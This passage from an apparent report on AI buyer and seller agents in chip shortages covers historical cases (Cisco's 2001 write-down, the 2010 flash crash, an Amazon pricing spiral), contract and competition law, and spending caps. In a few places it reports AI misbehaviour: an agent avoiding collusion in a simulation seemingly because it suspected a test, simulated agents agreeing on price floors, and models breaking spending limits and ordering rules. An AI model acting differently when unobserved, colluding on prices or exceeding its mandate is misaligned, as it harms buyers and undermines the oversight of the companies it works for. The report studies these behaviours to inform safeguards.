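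Agents may also behave better because they suspect a test. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down collusion because it was "risky and probably against the rules", apparently out of concern about penalties in the simulation. An agent that avoids collusion for that reason might collude in a real market if it saw little chance of being caught.

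## Case reports: past shortages and runaway trading programs

Unlike these simulations, past shortages put real factories and stock at risk, but people placed most of the orders. Trading programs have also triggered one another in real markets, but they were trading a textbook and stock-index futures, not scarce industrial parts. Such cases can show that a mechanism does damage outside a laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because failures attract more attention than uneventful shortages. It is also hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because nobody can rerun a case with one cause removed.

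### Cisco's surplus parts in 2001

Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct internet traffic. During the internet boom, its customers faced long waits, and many ordered the same equipment from several distributors, according to MHL News. Cisco's much-praised forecasting systems didn't allow for the duplicates. The company stockpiled components, added workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. The backlog then disappeared as customers cancelled their extra orders and few new ones came in.

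Suppose 1,000 customers each need one router, and half of them order it from two distributors. The manufacturer sees a backlog of 1,500, but 1,000 deliveries clear it because customers cancel their duplicate orders. If the manufacturer has bought parts for all 1,500, a third of the parts are left over, even though real demand never fell.

In the spring of 2001, Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. In its annual report, Cisco (2001) attributed the surplus to a sudden fall in demand after it had stockpiled parts that were previously scarce. Erica Plambeck of Stanford told MHL News that the losses would have been much smaller if management had recognised the double orders.

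Both explanations are probably right, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. CFO (2001) lists write-downs at several chipmakers that year, including $270 million at Agere and $260 million at Micron, and reports that worldwide chip sales in June were 30.7 per cent lower than a year earlier. This suggests a slump well beyond Cisco's own customers. But companies like Cisco had also ordered chips to fill inflated backlogs, so both causes may have contributed to the chipmakers' losses.

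Cisco's distributors could generally return unsold stock, which made excess orders cheap for them. Cisco had fewer ways to get out of its own orders. By the end of July it had settled some of its purchase commitments for $129 million less than it had set aside, and had found a use for parts it had written down by $49 million. It had scrapped other parts, and about $1.7 billion of the reserve remained. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported in May that Cisco was laying off 8,500 people.

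Duplicate orders would mislead a seller agent in the same way if each distributor passed on only its own total. Faster software would not help, because the totals would still not identify the final customer.

### The chip shortage of 2020–22 and the glut that followed

The next big shortage began when people working from home bought more electronics than expected. A lack of cheap, basic chips paralysed carmakers from Ford to Volkswagen, and smartphone makers stockpiled parts at exorbitant prices (Wu, Mochizuki and Lee, 2026, *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels deepening supply crunch for chips*).

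By the end of 2022, memory sales had dropped by almost a third and prices had collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Samsung cut production, SK Hynix followed several months later, and cuts continued across the industry throughout 2023.

Buyers had the same reason as Cisco's customers to place duplicate orders, and cancelling the duplicates would produce a slump like this one. The slump could also have come from companies using up stock they had really wanted, or from consumers buying fewer computers after the lockdowns. Sales figures can't separate these causes, but suppliers' records of cancellations, matched by final customer, might. The shortage was also worst in basic chips for cars and power supplies, while this glut was in memory, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison of one product.

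The glut may have made the next shortage worse. Tom's Hardware notes that the memory makers kept expanding, but less than they would have if orders had stayed strong.

### The memory shortage of 2025–26

Demand from AI data centres, rather than purchasing software, caused the current shortage of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. These data centres need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production towards it, leaving less ordinary DRAM for other buyers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's initial supply deals alone would require up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029, about double the world's output for high-bandwidth memory when the article was published.

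Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of a common memory chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. On the spot market, where buyers pay the day's price without a long-term contract, memory cost 30 to 50 per cent more. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but shipments were up only about 4 per cent, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

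Many buyers stockpiled. *System builders are panic-buying memory, and it could spark a chip shortage* (Maruccia, 2025) cites a DigiTimes report that Asus and MSI were "aggressively" building up memory stocks in late 2025. When Micron announced it would end its Crucial brand of consumer memory, the head of one PC maker described a "stampede" for the remaining stock. Wu and colleagues also quote an analyst who saw signs of panic buying among carmakers.

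Two published figures suggest that DRAM buyers ordered more than they needed. GF Securities put the gap between DRAM supply and demand at 4 per cent, while PC Gamer reported that Samsung could fill only 70 per cent of its DRAM orders. If buyers need 100 units, the industry supplies 96 and suppliers fill 70 per cent of orders, then buyers have ordered about 137. This estimate is rough because Samsung isn't the whole market. The GF figure also leaves out the stock that some industries need to rebuild low inventories, so some of the extra 37 units could be sensible restocking.

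### Who gets the memory

Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that memory chip suppliers now seek binding contracts of up to five years, and that a Citi analyst says customers must prepay 25 to 30 per cent of the cost or even help finance new factories. Some AI companies reportedly station employees near Samsung's plants to check deliveries daily. The chief executive of Karma Automotive, a small carmaker, flew to South Korea four times in six months to meet one supplier and still found it hard to get a decision.

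A buyer agent could offer a prepayment, but it would have trouble replacing those visits. It might also lose goods it had already secured. W5 Technologies, which makes communications equipment for defence customers, ordered servers months ahead and heard in late May that they were on their way. Days later, the supplier said it had moved them to a "more important order". W5 found replacements at three smaller manufacturers and met its deadline, but the replacements cost an extra $2,000 and needed more testing.

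Contracts have also become a weaker guide to delivery and price. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, said the company had contracts but couldn't get enough volume under them. Some large customers have signed contracts with what Tom's Hardware calls post-settlement pricing. The supplier delivers at an agreed price. At the end of the term, the customer pays the difference if the market price has risen, or the supplier bears the loss if it has fallen. A price limit in a buyer agent's mandate would be hard to apply to such a contract, because nobody knows the final price when the agent agrees.

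To curb hoarding, the three memory makers have started asking customers to name their own customers and say how much those customers ordered. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) attributes this to unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia, so there is no public record of how many orders the suppliers have reduced or refused. The screening addresses Cisco's mistake. If two distributors name the same phone maker as the final customer for the same 10,000 chips, the supplier can count the order once. The screening works less well when a phone maker asks for 10,000 chips but needs only 7,000.

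### Bots and buyers in a hurry

The clearest sign of automation by buyers comes from retail websites. DataDome's *Scarcity in DDR5 RAM Fueled by AI Demand Sparks Massive Scalping Surge* (2026) describes a campaign in which bots made about 50,000 requests an hour and checked each of 91 memory products every 6.5 seconds. The wider scraping also covered suppliers of industrial memory. BGR's *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic* (2026) reports that later in the year bots made up 91 per cent of the traffic to one retailer's DDR5 pages.

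DataDome, which sells protection against bots, says that bots buy up memory for resale. But the bots in its detailed example only loaded product pages and never used the shopping cart. The example shows that software was monitoring stock, but people or other programs could have made any purchases. Page views are also a poor measure of how many chips were bought. Bots may have taken some consumer memory from ordinary customers, but there is no good evidence that they caused the wider shortage.

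Companies mostly seem to be searching by hand. Ambrose Conroy, who runs the supply-chain consultancy Seraph, describes clients working through spreadsheets and cold-calling hundreds of brokers from makeshift war rooms. One client found a batch of memory modules at a broker in China but needed five days to approve the payment. By then the offer had expired and the asking price had risen by half, so the client didn't buy them.

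This is the best argument in these cases for giving an agent more authority in a shortage. An agent with a budget and permission to pay could have accepted the offer within minutes. But buying from an unfamiliar broker is risky. The head of Jolla, a Finnish phone maker, says that some brokers mix used parts into batches they sell as new, and his company now runs random electrical tests to find them. An agent that paid immediately would get the modules more often but would probably also buy more bad ones.

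By November 2026 the shortage showed little sign of ending. Team Group's chief executive expected the worst period to last until mid-2027 and did not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix expected shortages until 2030. Herbst reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, but the Hindustan Times article describes the company's DRAM as sold out through 2029.

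Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. The Harvard professor Willy Shih warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. If that happens again, buyers may be left with the surplus this time. Cisco's customers could cancel their extra orders and leave Cisco with the parts, but cancelling would be more expensive for a buyer that has prepaid 30 per cent under a five-year contract.

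### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones were priced at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the page for several days and worked out why, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. In one full cycle each price was therefore multiplied by

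0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which is growth of about 27 per cent a day. At that rate a price doubles roughly every three days, and it would take about 51 days to get from $135 to $23.7 million. Eisen's figures fit the rule closely. The higher price went from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93, an increase that takes eight cycles.

The spiral grows the way inflated orders do under rationing, with each round multiplying the last by a fixed factor. If each seller sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, prices will spiral whenever the product of the two multiples is greater than 1. This could happen without either seller misjudging demand, because neither rule used any information about demand, cost or stock.

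Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book. It may have planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered, and charged 27 per cent more to cover the cost and the trouble. This rule would be reasonable if the supplier set its prices independently, but it failed because profnath's price depended on bordeebook's. Brokers' agents in a chip shortage could easily make the same mistake if they list parts they don't yet have and base their prices on one another's listings.

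Nobody seems to have bought the book at those prices, and readers could buy used copies instead. An agent told to buy a new copy, with no price limit, would have found two offers, both in the millions. In a shortage, substitutes may have sold out, or a factory may not be allowed to use them.

After the price peaked on 18 April, profnath reset its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. The correction cost almost nothing and needed only one seller to act, since bordeebook's program followed prices down as well as up. But a week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that bordeebook was offering a used copy for $956.98, while another bookseller had one in better condition for $197.67.

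### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The fastest of these failures began with a single large sale of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. An investor used a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by US regulators the CFTC and SEC. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

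The investor had apparently made a sale of this size only once before. People handled part of that sale, which took five hours, according to Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*. This time, the program took about 20 minutes.

The program sold more when volume was high, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more sales. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun to pass the same contracts back and forth, which regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures for 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m., when these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. If such resale doubles volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program's target rises from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, although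 no new investor has arrived.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Over the same period, longer-term investors sold 80,000 contracts net and bought only about 50,000. The program's sales exceeded this imbalance of 30,000, so without them, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales if everyone else had behaved the same. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) concludes that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse.

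The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, said that trading then resumed at 1,056.75 points and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The pause ended the fall even though the sell program that had set it off kept running until 2:51.

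During the recovery, the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, but there were still far fewer of both than before, according to FIA, a futures industry trade association. The damage had also spread to individual shares, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous (PLANSPONSOR, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*).

The important mistake for procurement is treating activity as demand. Seller agents that raise prices as inquiries increase would make this mistake whenever one buyer contacts many suppliers about the same unit. If the higher prices prompted the buyer to contact more suppliers, the loop would resemble the one between the sell program and the high-frequency traders. No one has documented such a loop in procurement.

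A small charge for each trade might weaken such loops. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013) models two traders who buy and resell partly to protect themselves from each other. When they can trade often enough, a higher cost per trade can lower both traders' total expected costs by discouraging this defensive trading. Buyers who place duplicate orders out of fear of one another may be in a similar position.

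A pause would be less effective against a real shortage of goods. In the E-Mini market, a five-second pause gave buyers time to decide that the contracts had become cheap, and they could buy them without waiting for a factory to make anything. Pausing chip orders could stop them from escalating and give people time to remove duplicates, but it would not increase the supply of chips.

### Ordering programs in the spring of 2020

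Automated reordering also had to handle unusual demand when the pandemic began. Households suddenly bought far more toilet paper, flour and cleaning products, and some then bought less while they used up what they had. Shops that based their orders on recent sales had no data from comparable weeks.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a week, but sales rise to 300 a week for two weeks and then fall to 60. Its program forecasts weekly sales from a four-week average and holds enough stock to cover a two-week delivery time, like the retailer in the theory of the bullwhip effect. It orders 400 packs in each of the two busy weeks. These arrive over the following two weeks, when customers buy only 60 a week. By the second of those weeks, the program still forecasts sales of 180, three times what customers are buying.

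If the shelf runs empty, the program underestimates demand instead, because recorded sales leave out customers who wanted the product but couldn't buy it. A year later, a program that uses seasonal patterns may forecast the same rush again unless somebody removes those weeks from its data.

People intervened in several places the software didn't cover. Many shops limited how many packs each customer could buy. Planners can override a forecast when they know the past is a bad guide, and a supplier's staff can question an order for four times the usual amount. It would take the companies' own ordering records to establish how often they did so in 2020 and how much automated ordering added to the empty shelves. The spring of 2020 is therefore weaker evidence than the book or the flash crash, where observers could trace what the programs did.

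Human overrides don't always correct a program's mistakes, and an override made in a panic can be worse than an outdated forecast. Staff overrides were probably the source of the hoarding in the Chinese supermarkets that Bray and colleagues studied.

### How fast the failures spread and who stopped them

The cases differ most in how quickly they developed and in what remained afterwards.

| Case | Speed | Could anyone undo it? | Physical consequences | What ended it |
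|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001 | Months | Partly, by settling contracts and reusing parts | Scrapped and unused parts | Demand fell, and managers cut back |
| Chips, 2020–22 | Months to years | Slowly | Halted car production, then a memory glut | Demand fell, and makers cut output |
| Memory, 2025–26 | Days for spot prices, years for new factories | Not yet clear | Fewer devices, late or lost deliveries | Not over |
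| Amazon book, 2011 | One cycle a day | Yes, by resetting a price | None | Probably a person who noticed |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | Largely | None directly | An automatic pause |
| Reordering, 2020 | Days to weeks | Partly, once goods had shipped | Empty shelves or surplus stock | Demand settled, with help from purchase limits |

In the two cases driven by programs, the errors were mostly database entries, and people could reverse many of them. The industrial shortages moved more slowly but left unwanted parts and factories that couldn't run. Fully automated buyers and sellers could reach agreements quickly and still cause the slow, expensive consequences of an industrial shortage.

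Slow production gives people some time to catch errors. If a buyer agent places a false order for 10,000 chips, little is lost as long as someone cancels it before the supplier commits materials. Cisco's losses became hard to reverse because it and its contract manufacturers had bought parts based on the backlog.

That margin could shrink if suppliers also automate their own purchases. NEC's agent takes 80 seconds to adjust a delivery, and at that speed a false order could pass through four tiers of suppliers in a little over five minutes. Each tier would then have a commitment to the next, and cancelling the first order wouldn't automatically cancel the others. This estimate is based on one company's figure, and many suppliers would take longer. But mistaken orders didn't have to spread that fast to be expensive in these industrial cases.

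Runaway trading is also easier to diagnose or stop when someone can see the whole market. The Chicago exchange could stop all E-Mini trading because every trade went through its system. Eisen could diagnose the book's price because both sellers posted their prices on the same public page. Companies that buy chips negotiate privately with suppliers, distributors and brokers, so no single operator can see all the orders or pause them.

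## Law: who is bound and who gets the scarce goods

When nobody catches a bad deal in time, a court may have to resolve the dispute. Suppose a chip usually costs $10 and a supplier has 500 left. In the same second, its seller agent sells 500 chips to the pump factory's buyer agent and 500 to a ventilator maker's, at $100 per chip. No person approved either deal. The supplier can't fill both orders, and both buyers would rather pay $10.

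### Deals that no person reads

In most of the United States, a contract can form without a person acting for either side. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that states can enact as law, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* both contain this wording. An electronic agent can be any program that acts without a person's review, so the rule covers a simple reordering script as well as a language model.

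Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer. The act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which two companies that connect their agents have presumably done. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, including in New York, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company.

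These statutes prevent a company from escaping a deal merely because software made it, but ordinary contract law still determines the terms. The uniform act lets an individual undo a mistake, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the other side's program gave no chance to correct it. That protection doesn't cover a company whose own agent made the mistake.

Some countries set a condition for a party to be bound. Under Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), a party that deals with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the contract formed. Nobody has to read them, but if two agents agree within a second, the parties may dispute whether anyone could have.

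The most detailed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers programs whose output can vary, so it includes language-model agents. Article 5 protects contracts that no person reviewed. Article 7 attributes an agent's action to whoever uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising result alone does not change this attribution.

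Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a company can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system. The guide extends this to breaking a contract, so a supplier can't excuse a breach merely by blaming its agent. If the agent runs on a vendor's platform, the supplier may have a claim against the vendor, but the Model Law leaves that to other law.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the UN General Assembly could only recommend this one. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has spread to more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth's own model law dates from September 2025 and aims to help members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts (Atkinson, 2026). The Commonwealth's adoption of it doesn't change any member's law either. Companies in a cross-border chip deal would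 have to check what has been enacted in the country whose law governs their contract.

### When an agent does something unexpected

Article 8 of the Model Law is optional, so a country can enact the rest without it. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's agent if the company behind that agent could not reasonably have expected the action, and the party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

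Suppose the pump factory had told its agent to pay no more than $20. Some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested broke such limits, so the factory may have trouble showing that it could not have expected its agent to do the same. It must also show that the supplier should have known the agent was exceeding its limit. The limit was private, so the only clue was the price. In a calm market, a price ten times the usual one would be a strong clue. But after price rises like those in the memory shortage, a supplier could plausibly think a buyer was willing to pay $100.

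Article 8 would not help the supplier cancel one of its two sales either. Each buyer saw an ordinary offer of 500 chips and could not have known that the agent had promised them to somebody else.

Companies can agree on different rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved the May draft. According to the UNCITRAL guide, article 8 would leave in place agreements such as trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous transactions.

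### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a much more extreme price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, continually offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched outside prices. The program stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the exchange's order book emptied over the next six days. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

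B2C2, another trader, had given its selling program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to use when there were too few orders to set a price from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two customers paid 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won by four judges to one. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to draw users' attention to it.

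Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party actually knows that the other is mistaken about a fundamental term. If the party didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Neither company's staff knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

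Both programs were deterministic and their behaviour reflected what people had put into them, so the majority looked at the programmer's knowledge and intentions. It asked whether B2C2's programmer, its director Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

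Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". No third party had acquired rights in the bitcoin and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

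Mance's test is better suited to freak prices, because a programmer can rarely foresee the particular fault that will cause one. The majority's test gives companies more certainty that an automated deal will stand. In the chip dispute, both tests might lead to the same result. A trader who saw ether at 250 times the market rate would immediately suspect a fault, but one who saw a chip at ten times its usual price during a shortage might conclude that somebody badly needed it. A buyer that knowingly overpays to keep its production line running hasn't made a mistake.

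The decision is less helpful for language-model agents because the majority tied its approach to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop for machines that could be said to have minds of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* covers this harder case. No programmer at the supplier chose the price of $100. The closest equivalent to a programmer may be the employee who wrote the agent's mandate, but a court could also look at the vendor's engineers or at logs of what the agent did.

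The majority also counted what the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract formed, and this part of its reasoning should carry over more easily. If the supplier's sales manager notices on Monday that a faulty buyer agent is accepting absurd prices, and leaves the seller agent running to profit from it, Tuesday's contracts would be open to challenge. This gives companies an incentive not to monitor their agents, because a manager who never checks would have less knowledge for a court to examine. But the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

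### Two buyers and 500 chips

If both contracts stand, the supplier owes 1,000 chips and has 500. In the United States, article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in every state except Louisiana. Section 2-615, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, excuses a seller when an event makes delivery impracticable and both sides had assumed that such an event wouldn't happen. The excuse doesn't apply to the extent that the seller took on a greater obligation.

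The supplier with 500 chips would probably not be excused from delivering. Courts consider whether the seller caused the problem and whether it was foreseeable. Here the supplier's own agent sold the same chips twice, and no stock was lost. The supplier would therefore be in breach of its contract with at least one buyer. The outcome could be different if it had 1,000 chips when the deals closed and an unforeseeable fire then destroyed half of them.

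After such a fire, the Florida Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* requires the supplier to allocate what is left among its customers in any manner that is "fair and reasonable". The supplier may include regular customers without a current contract, as well as its own manufacturing needs. An equal division would give each buyer 250 chips. If the supplier also included a regular customer that normally takes 250, claims would total 1,250 chips. Filling 40 per cent of each claim would give the three customers 200, 200 and 100 chips.

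The official comment on section 2-615, which courts often consult although it isn't part of the statute, limits this freedom. It treats a share above a customer's normal past requirements as unreasonable. If prices have risen and the seller is in doubt, it should favour customers with contracts and divide supplies evenly among them, whatever price each has agreed. A seller agent that gives everything to the highest bidder, or fills inflated orders in proportion to their size, could therefore leave its company without a legal excuse for failing to deliver in full. The seller can also take later contracts into account, so an order doesn't automatically take priority because it arrived a fraction of a second earlier.

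These duties matter most when the shortage arises after the contracts are made. A supplier that hasn't yet promised the chips to anyone can generally choose its customers, subject to competition law and any government orders. The allocation rule also doesn't apply everywhere. The UN convention that covers many international sales of goods can excuse a seller for events beyond its control, but it has no express rule for dividing the remaining goods.

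The seller must also tell its customers promptly about the delay and the share each can expect. Under section 2-616, the buyer can then notify the seller in writing that it accepts its share or is ending the affected part of the contract. If it doesn't accept within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the contract lapses for the affected deliveries. If a buyer agent files the notice as a routine delay message, its company could lose the 250 chips it was entitled to. The code doesn't specify how an agent must handle such a notice, but failing to respond has the same consequence for an agent as for a person.

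If the supplier has no legal excuse for failing to deliver, the buyer can buy chips elsewhere and claim the extra cost. For example, if the contract price was $100 a chip and a broker charges $130, the buyer can claim $30 a chip, or $15,000 for 500. If the contract price was $10, the claim would be $60,000. A buyer that contracts at the height of a shortage can therefore claim less than one that contracted before it. The buyer can also claim for a stopped production line if the supplier had reason to know of that risk, but many supply contracts exclude such losses. If no substitute exists at any price, a court can order the supplier to deliver the chips, though the order may come too late for a factory that will run out next week.

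### Customers who come first

A contract can promise one customer first call on the supplier's output or a fixed share of it. Memory suppliers' recent demands for prepayment and five-year commitments give large customers a reason to ask for such promises. If the pump factory has first call, the supplier has probably taken on a greater obligation, which narrows its excuse under section 2-615. A seller agent that checks only the free stock would miss the promise, because it is in the contract and not in the inventory system. If two customers both have first call and there aren't enough chips for both, the supplier will have to compensate one of them.

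Government orders can override all of this. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first. Federal rules rate these orders DX or DO. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary ones. Companies have to pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a rated order for ventilators could give the ventilator maker priority for its chips. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows similar priority orders for semiconductors, but only once the EU has declared a crisis.

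Priority under these rules has to come from a real order. A buyer agent doesn't gain legal priority by describing its chips as medically essential, and a seller agent would need some way to check the rating. If the order is genuine, section 2-615 protects a supplier that complies with it in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid.

The Defense Production Act also restricts hoarding. When the president has designated a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it for resale above the prevailing market price. The government used this power for masks and other medical supplies in 2020. The restriction could apply to a buyer that takes delivery of a large surplus, but it fits phantom orders less well, because a buyer that cancels before delivery hasn't accumulated anything.

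### Is a tenfold price legal?

The United States has no general federal law against price gouging, but most states have one. These laws usually apply only during a declared emergency or a comparable disruption, and mainly to necessities. In California, sellers of covered goods generally can't charge more than 10 per cent above the pre-emergency price, unless their own costs have risen. New York instead prohibits "unconscionably excessive" prices during an abnormal disruption of the market.

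A chip sold for $100 instead of $10 would break California's limit, but it is doubtful that the law covers chips sold to the pump factory. California's list includes medical supplies and building materials, not industrial components in general. The ventilator maker has a better argument because its chips end up in medical equipment, but a chip isn't obviously a medical supply. New York's law is more promising for business buyers because it can reach any seller in the distribution chain and covers goods vital to public health and safety. A shortage caused by AI companies' demand for memory may not count as an emergency.

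Checking an agent's price against these laws would be easier than deciding whether they apply. California's percentage limit requires only simple arithmetic, although a standard like New York's requires judgement. The seller agent would also have to detect that its usual response to scarcity had become illegal.

### Shared pricing software

Whether a high price breaks competition law depends on how the sellers arrived at it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bars competitors from agreeing to fix prices. A seller doesn't break this rule by independently raising its price because stock is low, or by merely following a rival's increase. The messages in which simulated agents agreed on price floors would be strong evidence of an agreement if people had sent them. It is less settled whether a company has agreed to anything when its agent sends such a message without instructions. The silent coordination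 that researchers have seen between pricing programs is even harder to fit under section 1, because the law requires an agreement.

Sellers that use the same software raise a separate problem. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court in California held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. The hotel customers who sued had a weaker case because they no longer claimed that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Justice Department took a stricter view of pooled data in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on competing landlords' private data only if the data was at least 12 months old.

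In late 2025, New York State restricted the use of shared algorithms to set residential rents. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, is much broader and covers sales between businesses. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and also prohibits coercing another company into following the algorithm's recommendations. An algorithm is common if two or more parties use it and it draws on competitors' data. The law covers recommendations about availability and output as well as prices, so it could apply to software that advises rival chip suppliers how much stock to release.

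The same body of law complicates one remedy for inflated orders, in which a vendor programs every copy of its buyer agent to order only what its user needs. The law bars competing buyers from agreeing to hold down their purchases to lower the price, and the supplier might argue that they had done so through the vendor. The buyers would have a reasonable defence if each copy only reported its own company's true needs, but a weaker one if the software used all the customers' needs to decide how much each should buy.

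## Safeguards and the evidence for each

A court can award damages for a bad deal, but usually long after the factory has run out of chips. Companies can try to prevent bad deals by limiting what the agent may do, making surplus orders expensive, pausing sales or requiring a person to approve the deal. The best tests of these safeguards are simulations in which goods never really run out, so any judgment of how well they work in a shortage relies partly on inference.

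### Spending caps

The simplest guardrail blocks any order that exceeds a fixed budget. It has to run outside the agent, because a model can fail to follow its instructions. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

The same study tested a spending cap in the beer game, where four agents pass orders up a supply chain. The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. Average costs fell by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. When an agent ran out of stock and tried to place a huge order, the cap reduced the order, so the next firm up the chain didn't see a false surge in demand.

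For Qwen-3 4B, the paper gives a saving of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another, perhaps because it combines games of different lengths. The cap had a larger effect on this model's reliability. The spread between runs fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average cost, and the worst of 30 runs cost 45 per cent less.

The researchers knew in advance how much customers would buy, so they could easily choose a sensible cap. They warn that a cap that is too tight can stop an agent from responding to a real shock. A dollar cap also tightens when prices rise. Suppose the pump factory uses 100 chips a week at $10 each and caps its agent's spending at $2,000 a week. If the price rises to $50, the agent can buy only 40 chips a week. A cap of 200 chips a week avoids this, but the company then needs a separate price limit, which can also become outdated.

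Caps on order size could stop inflated orders from spiralling, but only if all the buyers keep to them. If the three buyers who need 50 units each and share 120 in proportion to their orders each order a maximum of 100, total orders reach 300 and each buyer receives 40. But if one buyer raises its own cap to 143 and orders that many, it gets the full 50 it needs and the other two drop to 35. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its cap in a shortage, unless the supplier enforces the limit.

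### Better information, voting and retraining

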